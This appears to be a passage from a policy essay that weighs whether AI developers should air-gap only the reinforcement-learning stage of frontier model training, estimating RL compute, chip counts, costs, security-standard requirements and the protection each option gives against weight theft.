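The largest test was a single run of 100,000 chip-hours on a model with 8 billion weights. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of the run, and it closely predicted the second half. They also found that some choices raise the ceiling, while others mainly change how quickly the model approaches it. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling of one early version from 52% to 61%. Longer reasoning and larger batches also raised it, and a larger model surpassed the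 small one's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) adds that better tasks and more accurate scoring can also raise the ceiling.

A company could use such a curve to stop a run once further gains are no longer worth the chip time, which would free an enclave sooner. The curve is less useful for deciding how large to make the building. The 100,000 chip-hours equal about 250,000 H100-hours, roughly one five-hundredth of Grok 4's RL if xAI meant equal chip-hours. The experiments were also mostly on mathematics and did not include the long sequences of actions that agents are trained on. According to *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), nobody can locate the ceiling reliably without a run long enough to reach it. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a curve with no ceiling fitted the data about as well,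 and predictions were reliable only up to about twice the compute already used, while an enclave's designer would need a forecast for 32 times that compute.

Companies that train large models report no ceiling so far. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows that the model's success on its training tasks rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of RL updates, and that it also improved steadily on tasks it had not seen. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that Anthropic sees the same pattern across a wide variety of RL tasks. Both companies have an interest in presenting RL this way. The pattern is also compatible with Ord's argument, because on a logarithmic curve each equal gain requires multiplying the compute again.

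### What to fix now and what to leave open

If RL keeps growing fourfold a year, a company designing an enclave today should look for a site that can supply most of a gigawatt, and plan to expand the enclave soon after it opens. An enclave built for a run like Grok 4's would still be useful for smaller models, but the company's best model would need many times that capacity. If growth stops after one more tenfold increase, the main run would need about 240 megawatts. With no growth, El Capitan's power supply would be more than enough.

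The company has to choose the land, the power connection and the secure building early, but it can order most of the chips later, when it knows how large its recent runs have been. Because the size of future runs is uncertain, a site with room for several secure halls, only one of them equipped at first, would be more suitable than a single building of fixed size. If RL grew less than expected, the company could use the spare halls to run finished models.

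It could also keep the RL phase small by putting more compute into pretraining, since Khatri and colleagues' larger model needed much less RL to reach the same performance. But that would leave more of the model's value at the less secure site.

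## Does the size of these runs defeat partial isolation? The argument premise by premise

The growth of RL suggests a simple argument against isolating only the last stage of training:

1. The RL phase now needs hardware on the scale of pretraining.
2. The company must isolate all the hardware that holds the weights.
3. An enclave that large costs about as much as isolating everything.
4. Isolating only the last stage therefore saves little.

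The argument is fairly strong when a company would otherwise isolate only its final training runs, from pretraining to release. It is much weaker when the company would otherwise have to isolate all its computing, because even a very large RL phase uses only a small part of it.

### Is RL as large as pretraining?

RL used about as much compute as pretraining for Beam and, by xAI's account, for Grok 4. Other models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and probably Gemini 2.5 Pro, performed well after RL that used only a few per cent as much compute as pretraining. The largest companies have published no ratio for their current models, so outsiders can't tell whether equal compute is the norm, but a company building an enclave should plan for it.

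A small RL phase can still be well worth isolating. About a year after o1 came out, Epoch AI estimated what reasoning training had added to OpenAI's models. It used a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores to estimate how much more pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much, although the reasoning training had most likely added less than 20% to the total compute. Some of the gain came from letting the model think for longer when it answers. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch attributed roughly half of the gain to training and half to longer thinking. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch checked showed essentially no improvement.

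But a thief who takes the base model can repeat a small RL phase cheaply, whereas repeating one like Grok 4's would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. So if the first premise is true, partial isolation is more expensive but also more useful.

### Which hardware has to be inside

Environments can stay outside the enclave, but this keeps few AI chips out of it, because environments run mostly on ordinary processors. Leaving experiments outside keeps out many more. A company can test most ideas on small models that nobody would try very hard to steal, though experiments on the newest weights must run inside the enclave. RAND explicitly allows for this kind of split. A company might protect its weights at level 4 and its methods only at level 2 if it thinks spies are more likely to target the weights.

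The drawback is that the thief may then get the methods. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, estimates that stealing a frontier model means moving about 2 terabytes, while a tenth of a company's most important insights from the past month might fit in a kilobyte. Dean also assumes that around 1,000 employees at a leading company have fairly broad access to such insights and could probably reproduce them from memory. If the base model and the methods are both outside the enclave, a thief who takes them mainly lacks the tasks and the computing power.

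The second premise also applies to chips not used for training. A server that answers customers' questions holds a full copy of the finished model, and serving a popular model may take far more chips than its RL run did. If the company serves the model from ordinary data centres, the enclave protects the weights only until release. If the company had to isolate the serving fleet as well, the size of the RL run would be a secondary concern.

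Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company close to automating its own AI research, where the model is worth more for internal work than as a product. The company could train the model in the enclave and keep using it there. Partial isolation makes most sense for such a model, or for one whose developer would pay a lot for a few months' head start.

### What it would cost to isolate "everything"

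The third premise depends heavily on what "everything" includes. The table takes xAI's claim about Grok 4 to mean equal chip-hours. It uses the earlier price of $80,000 per B300, which includes the chip's share of an ordinary site but no extra security.

| What the company isolates | B300s (calculated) | Cost before extra security (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| RL only, in 90 days | 22,500 | $1.8 billion |
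| Pretraining, then RL on the same chips, in 180 days | 22,500 | $1.8 billion |
| RL on one model while pretraining the next, 90 days each | 45,000 | $3.6 billion |
| A fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025 | 690,000 | $55 billion |

If RL needs as many chips as pretraining, an enclave built for RL can also pretrain the model first. Leaving pretraining outside then saves the company no money on the building, and only frees the enclave for the next model's RL three months sooner. But companies usually want to pretrain one model while they finish another, and in that case isolating only RL halves the number of chips the enclave must hold.

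The RL enclave has about 3% as many chips as the whole fleet, or 6–7% with room for a full-size trial run alongside the main one, so isolating only the enclave leaves far fewer chips to protect. Some of the fleet's chips serve customers, and the comparison is fair only if the company would otherwise protect those too. Even without them, the difference would be large, because OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research computing in 2024 as on final training runs.

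Security costs won't rise exactly in proportion to size, because some of the draft SL5 requirements cost about the same for 5,000 chips as for 50,000. These include a vetting programme, a process for testing and signing software, and guards who can respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if staff leave sensitive material out, or 15 if they lock it away. Other costs, such as shielded racks and tamper-resistant chips, grow with every rack added. The fixed costs slightly support the third premise, because a company that has already paid for the guards and the vetting can add chips to its enclave for less per chip than it paid at the start. But at these prices, the chips probably make up most of the cost of anything larger than a small pilot site.

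A company can also build a smaller enclave and accept a longer run. With 20,000 H100s, Grok 4's RL would take 256 days, or a little over eight months. RAND reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that pace continues, by the time the model is released, a competitor could match it with half the compute. That is a serious disadvantage for a commercial product. The delay may be acceptable for a model the company never planned to sell, though the company's own research would also have to wait for the model.

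### Working on an air-gapped network

The largest drawback of isolation may be slower work, which does not appear in a chip budget. Thiergart warned in her May 2025 talk that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of secret government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. She also thought it would be extremely hard to get frontier engineers to move to the desert to work beside a data centre. The draft standard she co-wrote ten months later largely deals with the relocation problem, because it allows the air-gapped network to include an office in San Francisco.

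RAND consulted experts, including 20 workshop participants, about how to protect AI companies' methods. They disagreed about whether such measures would benefit a particular company enough to justify the disruption, though both sides generally accepted that security was needed and that strict measures had high costs. Only one workshop participant had expertise in AI research, so the group was better placed to judge the security than the effect on researchers.

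Some of the measures would considerably change employees' daily lives. RAND's benchmark for protecting methods at level 4 includes air-gapped networks for production work and a ban on AI coding assistants that run elsewhere. Level 5 adds travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. An AI company has an advantage over other software firms because it can run its own coding assistant inside the network. But the assistant needs chips, and if it is one of the company's most sensitive models, those chips belong in an enclave too.

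OpenAI has been wary of full air gaps. Its *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* calls "airgap" an "underspecified term" that plays down the compromises for services that depend on connections. The company preferred flexible isolation that lets AI systems work offline, which is close to how it has trained its frontier models since October 2026. It had already used stricter separation for some proprietary technology, which it keeps on isolated, offline computers, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*.

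The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face strengthened the case for stronger isolation. Alspach (2026), in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, quotes security experts who think ordinary network restrictions may no longer be enough for models with the strongest hacking skills. They were discussing tests, which involve fewer people and less hardware than a training run, so their view does not settle whether a company could do months of RL under such isolation.

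A company can make the change less painful by preparing early. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a short post for heads of security, recommends projects that barely affect engineers at first. With employees' consent, the company could record which websites they use and find offline replacements, such as a downloaded copy of Wikipedia. It could also test a more secure way of accessing weights and let engineers return to the old one while the security team fixes whatever annoyed them. If the company waited for an emergency, engineers would have to accept whatever the security team could put together quickly.

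OpenAI's hurried changes in the summer of 2026 fit this warning. When OpenAI moved research jobs to more secure environments, it put safety and alignment work first, so other research had to wait. Its account of the costs and delays does not separate the one-off disruption of moving from any lasting loss of speed, so it is good evidence that a rushed move is expensive but weak evidence about everyday work in an enclave.

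The transition to SL5 could also take longer than the six months the task force is aiming for. Dean polled security professionals at workshops, and many thought it would take longer even if the government made it a top priority. Participants also generally agreed that companies would need government help. Dean's scenario allows about a year to move from SL3 to SL5 for weights.

Isolating only RL would spare most employees these restrictions. But the restrictions would still apply to the people who train and test the newest model, who probably change their code more often than anyone else.

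### Isolating only the end of the RL phase

The conclusion that partial isolation saves little depends on taking "the last stage" to mean the whole RL phase. A company could instead do most of the RL in an ordinary data centre and move the model into the enclave for the final part.

If xAI had isolated only the final 10% of a 123-million-H100-hour RL phase, that part would have taken 12.3 million H100-hours. About 17,000 H100s could supply that in 30 days, as could about 6,700 B300s, which would cost roughly $540 million before extra security. The company would still need the complete RL system inside the air gap, including signed software, environments and monitoring, so those preparations would cost almost as much as they would for the whole phase.

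A thief could then steal the checkpoint from just before the move. The loss to the company depends on how much the model still had to learn, which can be roughly estimated from the S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted to their runs. The first three rows of the table use that curve with B = 2, and the midpoint is where the model has made half of its possible gain. The last row assumes that the score has no ceiling and rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, over a total 10,000-fold increase in compute.

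| Where the run ends | Share of RL's gain from the last 10% of compute | Compute to isolate if the thief is to get only half the gain | H100s for that, over 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the midpoint | 10% | last 42% | 24,000 |
| At 3 times the midpoint | 2.3% | last 70% | 40,000 |
| At 10 times the midpoint | 0.2% | last 90% | 51,000 |
| No ceiling | 1.1% | last 99% | 56,000 |

All the values in the table are calculated. In every case, the thief gets at least nine-tenths of what RL added, as well as everything from pretraining. On OpenAI's o3 chart, the last 10% of the compute would have added about 0.7 percentage points of accuracy if accuracy rose evenly with the logarithm of compute.

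To deny the thief half of the gain, the company would have to isolate most of the phase unless it stopped the run early. If the run continues to three times the midpoint, the required enclave is 70% as large as one for the whole phase. Isolating only the end would keep the enclave small but give up most of the protection.

The missing tenth is also cheap to replace. At $2 an hour, 12.3 million H100-hours cost about $25 million. If the developer sells access to the finished model, the thief can also buy access and train the stolen checkpoint to imitate the finished model's answers. In January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying its models by training on their answers, according to Maginative.

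These calculations could understate the value of the final part of a run. Khatri and colleagues' curve describes average success on a fixed set of mathematics problems, and a small improvement can matter more on long tasks. If a model must get all 100 steps of a task right, raising its reliability per step from 99.0% to 99.2% increases its chance of finishing from 37% to 45%. The curve also applies only if the tasks stay the same throughout. A developer that introduced new tasks at the end could teach the model something the earlier checkpoint lacked entirely.

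The best use of a short isolated stage is to train on the company's most sensitive material after doing general training outside the enclave. The order of training might not matter much to the finished model, since Khatri and colleagues found that the choice and order of problems mainly affected how quickly a model learned and hardly changed the best performance it could reach. They did not test saving a whole subject for last, though. It may also be hard to keep a dangerous skill out of the earlier training, because a model that has learned to find and fix bugs has already learned much of what it needs to exploit them.

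The American military is considering an arrangement of this kind. The Decoder, citing MIT Technology Review, describes plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* adds that the companies would train copies of the models in a data centre cleared for classified work. The isolated stage can be small and still worth protecting, because a thief who stole the commercial model would get none of the classified material. But the arrangement would protect the Pentagon's data, not the model's general ability, which would remain in the company's ordinary data centres.

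A company could move a model into the enclave when it becomes dangerous enough, instead of fixing a percentage in advance. The draft SL5 standard already uses capability thresholds, and OpenAI applied its strictest safeguards to its Astra models after deciding that they might have critical hacking abilities. But OpenAI decided this on 7 August 2026, when it was already training and testing Astra in its research clusters, and it then had to pause many of those jobs until it could move them. A company using this approach would have to test checkpoints often and start the move well below the threshold, because any copy left in the ordinary data centre could be nearly as capable as the one in the enclave.
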